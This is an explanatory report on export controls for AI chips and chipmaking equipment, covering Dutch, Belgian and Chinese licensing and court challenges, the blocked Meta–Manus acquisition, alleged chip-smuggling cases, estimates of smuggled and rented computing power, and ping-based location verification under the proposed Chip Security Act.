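### Dutch licences for chipmaking machines

The Dutch government has more influence over AI chips than the EU list suggests because the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. These machines use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon, and chipmakers need them to make the leading AI chips. The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to ship one to China.

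Controls on its older machines, which use deep ultraviolet light, came later. Article 9 of the EU regulation lets a member state control unlisted items for reasons of public security or human rights. The Netherlands used this power to require licences for the more advanced deep ultraviolet machines from September 2023, extended the requirement to two older models a year later, and added certain measuring and inspection equipment in April 2025.

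The Dutch government gave three aims when it announced the policy in March 2023: to keep Dutch goods out of undesirable military uses, to avoid long-term strategic dependence on others, and to preserve the country's technological lead. Only the first resembles a traditional reason for export control. The policy applied to all destinations outside the EU, although Chinese factories were the customers most affected.

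The Dutch government can also withdraw a licence. On 1 January 2024 ASML announced that the government had partially revoked a licence for two models of its machines, which affected a few customers in China. Under Dutch administrative law, ASML could have filed an objection within six weeks and then gone to court. Neither step automatically suspends a decision, but a judge can order a provisional suspension. ASML does not appear to have publicly challenged the revocation. It needs the same officials' approval for every later sale of these machines. Anthropic likewise needed officials' approval when it negotiated with the Commerce Department instead of suing.

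An outsider would struggle to find out what the Dutch government had approved. It publishes figures on its dual-use licences, but Reuters reported in January 2025 that they would exclude most of ASML's sales to China.

### The Dutch F-35 case

An American-owned warehouse in the Netherlands supplies F-35 parts to several countries under a permanent Dutch licence from 2016. After Israel began its war in Gaza in October 2023, the minister reviewed the licence and let exports to Israel continue. The groups Oxfam Novib, PAX and The Rights Forum sued in the civil courts, where Dutch law lets foundations and associations bring claims on behalf of wider interests.

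The challengers lost at first, but on 12 February 2024 the Court of Appeal in The Hague found a clear risk of serious violations and ordered the exports to stop. The government appealed and, in the meantime, amended the licence to exclude Israel.

The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2025) overturned the order on 3 October 2025. It ruled that the minister had no duty to review a licence when circumstances changed, but that if he did review one, he had to apply the mandatory criteria. It agreed with the appeal court that he had not assessed whether there was a clear risk of serious violations, but held that the appeal court should not have made that assessment itself. The Supreme Court gave the minister six weeks to reassess the licence and said that the groups could challenge the result in court.

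The ruling did not restart the exports, because the amended licence remained in force. According to TRT World's *Netherlands keeps F-35 parts ban on Israel despite court ruling*, the government said within hours that resuming them would be unreasonable in the circumstances. It completed the formal reassessment on 13 November. The cabinet kept Israel excluded because, according to a letter published by the Tweede Kamer (2025), the lower house of the Dutch parliament, a month of ceasefire was too short to judge whether it would last. The cabinet promised another reassessment within six months, and the Dutch government reports that it carried this out in mid-May 2026.

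Although the campaigners lost their court order, they kept most of what it had given them. PAX's *Crucial victory* says that no Dutch F-35 parts had gone directly to Israel since February 2024. That covers only direct exports, and according to the cabinet's letter, the reassessment did not cover exports to other countries in the programme. The cabinet refused to release the reassessment to parliament, saying in a written answer, also published by the Tweede Kamer, that it contained information that could harm relations with other countries.

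The peer-reviewed article *De Hoge Raad over de F-35-uitvoer naar Israël* points out that reviewing a licence is voluntary, but applying the criteria in a review is compulsory. This could discourage reviews, because a minister has no duty to test an old licence against new facts but may end up in court after reopening it. The problem would be at least as serious for a long-running licence to ship chips or chipmaking machines, since the buyer's customers can change many times while the licence is valid.

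### Suspension in Belgium

Belgium's regions license arms exports. Wallonia, the French-speaking south, also owns FN Herstal, one of the country's main arms makers, so the regional government can profit from sales it approves. Belgium's human rights league and a coalition of peace groups challenged several Walloon licences for arms bound for Saudi Arabia.

They went to the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, which can suspend a decision before ruling on it in full. For a suspension, the claimant must show that the case is too urgent to wait for the final judgment and that at least one of its legal arguments is serious. In June 2018 the Council suspended some of the licences because the region had not adequately shown how it had assessed the criteria. It annulled licences in June 2019. Wallonia then granted new ones, and the Council suspended some of those in August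 2020.

The Council examined whether the regional government had carefully considered the risk that Saudi Arabia would misuse the weapons and had explained its conclusion, much as the British court did in 2019. The claimants did not have to prove that misuse would occur. The British judges left existing licences in force, while the Belgian judges stopped deliveries under the licences they suspended, although an exporter can still defeat a suspension by shipping before it takes effect.

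Wallonia could also replace an annulled licence with a better-reasoned one. A government determined to approve a sale can usually do so eventually if it documents the assessment the law requires.

### China's two licensing systems

A dealer in Shenzhen would face two sets of rules, one for dual-use items and one for other sensitive technology.

China's Export Control Law took effect on 1 December 2020. It covers dual-use items, military products, nuclear materials, and other goods, technologies and services that affect national security. Like American law, it treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. The government can impose temporary controls on unlisted items for up to two years at a time. An exporter also needs a licence for any other item if it knows, or officials tell it, that the item may endanger national security or be used for terrorism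 or weapons of mass destruction.

China imports the best AI chips, so its controls focus on other parts of the supply chain. Since 2015 it has required export licences for certain high-performance computers, based on their 64-bit performance. In October 2025 the Commerce Ministry announced that it would decide case by case whether to allow exports of rare earths used to make advanced chips or to develop AI with potential military uses. The next month it suspended this measure until 10 November 2026, under the truce in which the United States suspended its Affiliates Rule.

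China controls the export of algorithms mainly through a separate catalogue of prohibited and restricted technologies. In August 2020 it added several AI technologies to the restricted part, including speech recognition and the personalised recommendation of content based on data analysis. TikTok uses the second of these to select videos. President Trump was trying to force ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business at the time, and the change gave the Chinese government a say in any sale that included the algorithm.

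In China, a company that wants to export a restricted technology needs approval to begin substantial negotiations and again for the signed contract. The catalogue of restricted technologies has no general entry for the weights of large language models, and Chinese developers publish theirs freely. The National Law Review notes that Z.ai, for example, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it. Officials have broad enough powers to stop such releases if they decide that national security requires it.

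### Who decides in China, and who can object

China's Commerce Ministry decides most applications to export dual-use items, normally within 45 working days. Article 13 of the Export Control Law requires it to consider national security and interests, international obligations, the type of export, the sensitivity of the item, the destination, the end user and end use, and the exporter's compliance record. "National interests" is broad enough to include almost any foreign-policy aim.

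Under Article 41, a refused applicant can ask for administrative reconsideration, an internal review. The Commerce Ministry conducts the review itself, because national ministries reconsider their own decisions. The applicant has 60 days to apply, and the ministry normally has 60 days to answer, which it can extend by 30. Companies can usually sue after losing a reconsideration, but Article 41 makes the ministry's decision on a licence refusal final, and China's law on administrative lawsuits bars courts from hearing cases that a statute leaves to an agency's final decision.

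Article 41 covers refusals but does not mention fines. A company refused permission to export an algorithm under the technology catalogue also has stronger formal rights, because the regulations on technology trade let it choose between reconsideration and a lawsuit. A foreign buyer might be able to object if it can show that a decision affected its legal rights.

In China, campaign groups cannot sue agencies in the public interest. Prosecutors can, but mainly over matters such as pollution, food safety and state property.

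A decision stays in effect during reconsideration unless the reviewing body thinks a suspension is necessary or reasonable, or another rule provides for one. As in the United States, suspending a refusal would not give the applicant a licence.

### Meta's purchase of Manus

The Chinese government can also stop technology from leaving the country by blocking the sale of the company that owns it. Butterfly Effect, which started in Beijing in 2022, owns Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks such as booking a trip or analysing a market. After launching Manus in March 2025, the company moved to Singapore, cut most of its Chinese staff and stopped serving customers in China. On 29 December 2025, Meta announced that it was buying the company for about $2 billion.

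The first official attention to Meta's deal for Manus came on 8 January, when a Commerce Ministry spokesman said the government would examine it, according to Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026). Small's *Meta Thought It Had a $2 Billion Deal for AI Startup Manus* (2026) reports that the investigation concerned possible violations of export controls and technology transfer laws.

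The government then used a different law. On 27 April, the office in China's main planning agency that reviews foreign investment for security risks prohibited the acquisition and told the parties to withdraw. OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) reports that the public statement was one line long and did not name Meta. Zhou's *The Meta-Manus deal* (2026) describes the decision as probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign takeover in China's AI sector under the review rules that took effect in 2021.

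This law suited the purpose better than export control. An export case would have required officials to identify a controlled technology and show that Manus had transferred it without permission. In an investment review, officials only have to find a risk to national security, and the Foreign Investment Law makes their decision final, with no right even to internal reconsideration. In the United States, by contrast, Ralls, the Chinese-owned company that President Obama ordered to sell its wind farms, could at least make the government disclose its unclassified evidence.

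The Chinese government published no reasons for its decision, so it is unclear why its review rules applied to Manus. Zhou describes Manus as a Chinese company, while Caixin calls it Singapore-based. The rules cover direct and indirect investment in China, so the government presumably relied on the businesses or assets that remained there. Another founder who has moved to Singapore cannot tell how much of a company has to leave China before its sale is no longer subject to review.

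The parties complied. Manus announced in August that it was separating from Meta, and on 1 September it said it had resumed independent operations under its founders, according to Global Times' *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*. Some users had to back up and restore their data. In October the company raised more than $500 million from investors including Tencent. Boursorama's *La start-up d'IA Manus lève plus de 500 millions de dollars* cites earlier press reports of a $4 billion valuation, twice what Meta had offered. It also says the authorities had reportedly kept two of the founders from leaving China for a time. Such restrictions would discourage a company from contesting a decision even if the law allowed a challenge.

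### How far the arms cases apply to chips

The European campaigners who succeeded did so because the licensing criteria protect civilians. A group could make a similar argument against selling AI servers to an interior ministry that uses face recognition to find dissidents. The group would have to connect general-purpose chips to repression, which is harder than connecting a bomb to an air strike, but past purchases and the ministry's contracts might provide evidence.

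The argument is much weaker for the concern behind most chip controls, that a rival state will gain a military or technological advantage. The British criteria and Article 15 both allow governments to refuse a licence on security grounds. But a campaign group that thinks a minister has underestimated a security risk would be asking judges to second-guess the executive on security, where they defer to it most. European courts are therefore more open than American ones to challenges from outsiders, but mainly to challenges based on human rights and the laws of war.

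| System | Main criteria | Can outsiders challenge an approval? | Does a challenge suspend the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | National security and foreign policy, with presumptions that vary by item and destination | Campaign groups almost never; a competitor if it can prove a lost sale or delayed order | No; BIS can grant a stay in some appeals, and courts rarely intervene |
| Britain | Eight published criteria, which ministers may depart from for good reason | Yes, by judicial review if they have a sufficient interest | No, unless the court orders it |
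| European Union | International obligations, sanctions, national security policy, human rights, end use and diversion | Depends on the member state; Dutch and Belgian courts have heard campaign groups in arms cases | Depends on the member state; Belgium's Council of State has suspended arms licences |
| China | National security and interests, international obligations, destination, end use and end user | No route for campaign groups | No, unless the reviewing body allows it or another rule provides for it |

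## Enforcement of chip controls and its gaps

BIS can attach conditions to a licence, but once the eight H100s are in Malaysia, it relies largely on others to learn where they go. The seller has to check its customer, the operator has to use the server as promised, and Malaysian officials control what leaves their ports.

### Checks, inspections and penalties

The exporter checks every party to a sale against the government's lists and looks for **red flags**, signs that the stated buyer or destination may be false. One example is a new company that orders 500 servers for a building without the electricity to run them. BIS can treat an exporter that ignores a red flag as having known of the violation.

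Cadence Design Systems, an American maker of chip-design software, supplied a Chinese customer that BIS identified as an alias of the National University of Defense Technology, a listed party. BIS said Cadence had reason to know this. The company agreed to plead guilty in 2025, and Miller & Chevalier puts its combined penalties and forfeitures at $140 million.

BIS itself also looks for diversion. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told Tavenner (*Should We Track AI Chips?*, 2026) that its methods include trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips from industry, companies' own disclosures and inspections abroad. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) cites a Reuters report that American authorities have secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of advanced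 chips.

BIS calls its inspections abroad **end-use checks**. An officer visits the buyer before BIS grants a licence, or visits the site after delivery to see whether the goods are there. BIS completed about 1,500 checks in fiscal 2023, covering all kinds of goods. In 2025 it had roughly a dozen export control officers abroad, and only one of them covered Southeast Asia and Australia.

Congress has since added $44 million to BIS's fiscal 2026 budget, bringing it to about $235 million, and the bureau has begun hiring more agents and overseas officers. It has asked for another $215 million for fiscal 2027, which would more than double its enforcement team.

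ECRA allows prison sentences of up to 20 years for wilful violations. BIS can also impose civil penalties of up to twice the transaction's value or a fixed sum of a few hundred thousand dollars, whichever is higher, without proving intent. In February 2026 Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, agreed to pay about $252 million, the maximum for transactions worth about $126 million. Its staff had used a test from customs law to decide that equipment assembled in South Korea was no longer American.

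A company that reports its own violations can expect more lenient treatment. The Justice Department declined to prosecute Bosch, partly because the company had disclosed its unlicensed sales involving Huawei.

Fines work best against companies with money and staff in the United States. BIS would struggle to collect a fine from a broker in Bangkok. It can issue a denial order against the broker or put the broker on the Entity List, but the broker can then start another company under a new name.

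### False buyers and transit countries

In the largest case so far, prosecutors in New York charged three people in March 2026 with diverting servers made by a company widely believed to be California's Super Micro Computer. According to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*, prosecutors say a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. They allege its suppliers' contacts had servers repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China.

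The $2.5 billion is the value of the servers purchased, and prosecutors have not shown that all of them reached China. They allege that most did, including at least $510 million worth delivered between late April and mid-May 2025.

Prosecutors also allege that brokers fooled a Commerce Department inspector by filling a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers after the real ones had gone to China. The brokers allegedly used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the dummies.

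The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor, pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, has not pleaded guilty, and Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, is a fugitive. The charges against both men remain allegations, and prosecutors have not charged the company.

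In a smaller case, the Texas company Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025. Prosecutors said they had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counts 1,776 H100s from this case as having reached China, based on the plea agreement.

A year later, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a Californian computer company. According to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*, prosecutors allege that he and others sent servers worth more than $300 million to China through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024. The paperwork allegedly named buyers and destinations that needed no licence. Lui had been charged but not convicted when the Justice Department announced the case on 1 October 2026.

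Smugglers routed chips through Malaysia and Singapore partly because exporters did not need a licence to ship there. Since the November 2026 rule, a false buyer in either country has had to deceive BIS as well as the exporter, unless the buyer qualifies for the exemption for American companies.

Trade statistics also suggest diversion through Malaysia. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference is consistent with smuggling but does not prove it, because two customs services can record the same goods under different codes or countries of origin.

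Another route may begin inside the United States. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) cites a CBS News investigation into Chinese-owned American companies. Some obtained advanced chips, then leased or sold them to companies in Southeast Asia. A sale within the United States does not by itself trigger the chip controls, and the original seller may not know that the buyer later sends the chips abroad.

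### Renting instead of smuggling

Chinese companies have had less reason to smuggle chips because they could rent them abroad. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have used Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres to train their latest language models. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s through a Japanese cloud provider. Carnegie considered such arrangements legal under the rules in force in May 2026, although BIS now claims that some of the underlying chip sales needed licences.

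Tencent's 15,000 B200s have a combined TPP of 540 million, or 45 times the threshold in the November rule, so the rule affects very large contracts as well as small ones near the limit. Many Chinese customers have reserved computing power for five to seven years, so data centres will have to seek licences or break contracts they signed under the old rules.

### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed International is a Singaporean cloud company that has rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers. American authorities suspect it of diverting chips to China and are conducting a criminal investigation. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and that it complies with export controls.

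- **2023 to November 2025:** Megaspeed imports at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, according to press reporting quoted by Epoch AI. Nvidia later catalogues equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.
- **2024:** The Commerce Department opens an investigation.
- **May 2025:** Commerce asks Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed.
- **June 2025:** Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. Commerce agents and Singaporean police inspect the company and interview an executive. The Justice Department subsequently takes the lead.
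- **Mid-November 2026:** The two departments publish this account of the investigation after criticism that Commerce had not restricted the company.
- **23 November 2026:** Commerce adds Megaspeed and six linked companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List.

The dates from 2024 to June 2025 come from the departments' joint statement, as reported in The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*. The figure of 50,000 missing processors is inferred from two counts, and Epoch AI's calculations are consistent with none of them having reached China.

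According to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), BIS listed the seven companies because of a "significant risk" of diversion, but did not state that any diversion had occurred. The companies need a licence for everything subject to the EAR, and BIS will apply a presumption of denial to applications. BIS had to name each company because it has suspended the Affiliates Rule.

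Officials and legislators disagree about why Commerce took so long to blacklist Megaspeed. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly complained about the company's absence from the list before it was added, and that he also asked whether Nvidia had known its client. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* describes a letter in which Senator Maria Cantwell accused Commerce of delaying despite repeated security warnings.

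President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have waited to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. BIS had added nobody to the list since October 2025, and Reuters reported in June that the government was also holding back more than 100 other listings, including DeepSeek and the memory-chip maker CXMT, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

But diplomacy is a weaker explanation for the earlier months. BIS listed 32 parties in September 2025 and 29 in October but left out Megaspeed, which its agents had already inspected. The legal standard probably did not prevent a listing, because it requires only a significant risk. Officials may have wanted to protect the criminal investigation, though Megaspeed had known about the government's interest since the inspection.

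House and Senate Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia influenced the case. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) cites a *New York Times* report that the case moved to the Justice Department after a senior Nvidia executive contacted Commerce officials. The timing does not prove that the contact caused the move. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026), also citing the *Times*, reports that the Justice Department had asked Commerce for the case.

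### How much computing power China smuggles and rents

Analysts usually measure smuggling in H100 equivalents, based on speed at 8 bits. A B200 counts as about 2.3 H100s.

The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) estimated smuggling in 2024 partly from Chinese online marketplaces, where it found 132 listings for controlled chips, along with photographs of supposedly smuggled goods. Sellers' claims about their stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, though sellers can exaggerate, and several may advertise the same chips. To estimate smuggling for the whole year, CNAS multiplied the estimated number of sellers by sales per seller.

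Epoch AI combined this approach with a second one based on indictments and press investigations. The alleged cases add up to nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch reduced this total to account for false claims and chips that may never have reached China, then added an allowance for undetected smuggling.

The estimated total depends heavily on the share of smuggling that investigators are assumed to have found. 100,000 confirmed chips imply a total of 125,000 if investigators have found 80 per cent of all smuggling, and 1 million if they have found only 10 per cent. Epoch considered any share in this range plausible, with 25 per cent as its middle estimate.

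Estimates of rented computing capacity are less developed. *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Singh) cites a projection by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reports the institute's figures for this capacity as 1 million H100 equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. These figures appeared before the November rule, which could make the 2027 projection too high.

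| Estimate | What it measures | Method | Central figure | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Smuggled in 2024 | Sellers × sales per seller | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| Aqib Zakaria, ChinaTalk | Smuggled by the end of 2025 | Extends the CNAS estimate | 452,000 H100 equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Smuggled by the end of 2025 | Combines alleged cases with estimates of resale | 660,000 H100 equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
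| Institute for Progress | Rented in 2026 | Projection of remote access | 1 million H100 equivalents | Not given in these press accounts |

The three smuggling estimates are not independent, because Zakaria started from the CNAS figure and Epoch borrowed part of its method. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Epoch excluded rented computing power, so the smuggled and rented totals measure different things.

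Nvidia says the diversion found by authorities and journalists is "a drop in the ocean" compared with the capacity China already has. Epoch's median estimate of diverted computing power is about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power but roughly a third of China's. The alleged cases alone equal about a quarter of what China obtained legally or made itself, so the diversion is hard to call negligible if most of the allegations are true.

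### Measures in Malaysia and Singapore

According to Wong's *Malaysia Tightens Rules on Movement of U.S.-Made AI Chips*, Malaysia began requiring permits in July 2025 for high-performance U.S.-origin AI chips entering or leaving the country. This gives officials a record of the chips' arrival and any later departure, which the American seller usually lacks. But the permits depend on honest declarations, and an import permit does not establish who will use the chips.

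The government is also drafting a law that would require disclosure of each data centre's operator, location, electricity use and number of imported AI processors. Electricity use would help check the other figures. A site that claims to run 10,000 H100s should draw several megawatts, and far lower consumption would suggest that the chips are idle or elsewhere.

The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia's data centres towards American giants* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade ministry denies ever clearing Megaspeed or its local affiliate, Speedmatrix. The ministry says its routine visits did not amount to clearance. On 13 November Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said there was no indication that chips linked to the controversy had left Malaysia. The ministry and customs were still investigating whether companies had re-exported any.

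Singapore has investigated Megaspeed over possible false declarations about servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia and may have continued elsewhere. The offence would be a false statement to Singaporean authorities, so prosecutors there would not have to enforce American export law. They took a similar approach in February 2025, when they charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading server suppliers about the final users. Epoch AI's database links these cases to about 15,600 H100s, worth about $390 million.

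### How location verification would work

CSET compared five ways to check where a chip is: physical inspections, inspections by post, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. It judged each by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and one form of geolocation, based on "pings", met all four criteria.

In a ping-based check, a trusted server sends a message to the chip and measures how long the answer takes. The message cannot travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the time sets a limit on the distance:

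Maximum distance = 300 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

Suppose the server is in Singapore and the chip is said to be across the border in Johor. If the reply arrives within 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away and cannot be in China. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 17 milliseconds, and a smuggler could lengthen that delay but not shorten it.

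A slow response proves much less, because a congested network also causes delays. A chip that doesn't respond may be broken, disconnected or in China. The method also needs a secret key in each chip to sign its responses. Anyone who extracted the key could use a machine in Johor to send responses for a chip in Shenzhen.

Pings could have exposed the alleged use of dummy servers, which had convincing serial numbers but no working chips to respond. They would not reveal the Shanghai company's use of the eight H100s by remote login, since the server would still be in Malaysia. They also would not disable a smuggled chip. Pings would give investigators a lead, but investigators would still have to find out what happened.

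Verifying chips' locations with pings could be fairly cheap. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the AI policy institute IAPS, concludes that software alone could probably do this in the near future. CSET's researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different costs and smuggling patterns, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. The researchers still recommend inspections to follow up suspicious results.

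### The Chip Security Act and its critics

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to detect whether exported AI chips have been diverted. Chipmakers would also have to notify the government of suspected diversion, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Eastland reports that the version agreed for the defence bill, which is not yet law, would allow either location tracking or inventory monitoring.

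The industry's main objection is technical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account.

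Nvidia's later conduct supports Foster. On 30 November it announced that smaller specialised cloud providers outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which identifies and locates Nvidia products. BIS will be able to audit the results, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*. This makes it hard to argue that tracking is impossible. However, tracking a cooperative customer is much easier than tracking a smuggler, so the announcement does not show how well the software would resist tampering.

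Tech Policy Press's *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a chip's location reveals little without context, because a chip in Singapore might serve an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. That is a good reason not to rely on location alone, but many alleged smuggling schemes involved moving chips into China, which location checks could reveal.

Other critics think the bill is too weak. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version that a House committee passed in March, which gave Commerce up to a year to impose the requirement and allowed "periodic" inspections as one way to meet it. Rehman points out that a company with advance notice of an inspection could hide the evidence. Commerce could solve this without new legislation by requiring random inspections.

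Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year. It would require a licence to operate an advanced processor, and the processor would have to verify the licence before connecting. This could make stolen chips less useful, but it could also let governments or hackers disable chips in lawful use.

### Whether the controls have slowed Chinese AI

The best evidence that the controls matter is China's shortage of advanced chips. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, cites Institute for Progress estimates that American output in 2026 will be equivalent to about 6.9 million of Nvidia's B300 chips. Huawei's is expected to be equivalent to only 62,000 to 160,000, or about 1 to 2 per cent as much computing capacity. Without controls, Chinese companies could have made up much of the shortage by buying American chips.

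DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that the company's problem was bans on chip shipments, not money. Chan told Congress that limited access to large-scale computing and capital is one reason Chinese companies have focused on efficient models and practical uses of AI. His testimony suggests that the controls have influenced what Chinese companies build, although a shortage of capital would have had some of the same effects.

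The strongest evidence on the other side is that Chinese models remain close behind American ones. ServerNews reports an Institute for Progress estimate that they lag by about six and a half months, even though the United States has about 16 times as much computing power. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports the institute's calculation that the difference in computing power alone would imply a lag of about 13 months, and that distillation recovers about half of that. These figures suggest that the controls have slowed China somewhat, but much less than the gap in chips might imply.

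Any estimate of the delay also depends on what would have happened without controls. Chinese companies might have bought many more chips, but they might also have developed efficient methods more slowly. The controls have probably given Huawei more customers. Singh reports that DeepSeek plans to train its next model mainly on Huawei chips. If Huawei can make enough chips, American controls will lose much of their effect, but judging by Huawei's 2026 output, that still seems years away.

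The effects of the controls are also hard to separate from those of China's own policies. In 2026 the Chinese government kept many licensed H200s out of the mainland while Chinese companies rented better chips abroad. A chip shortage inside China that year was therefore partly Beijing's choice. The case that US controls had a large effect is stronger for 2023 to 2025 than for 2026, and stronger for the number of chips China had than for the quality of its models.

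The controls have probably delayed Chinese AI by months rather than years. They may have done more to limit how many people Chinese companies can serve and how many experiments they can run, because both still require chips even when training is efficient. Stricter limits on renting chips could increase this effect if BIS can find out who uses each data centre, which is harder than finding out where its chips are.
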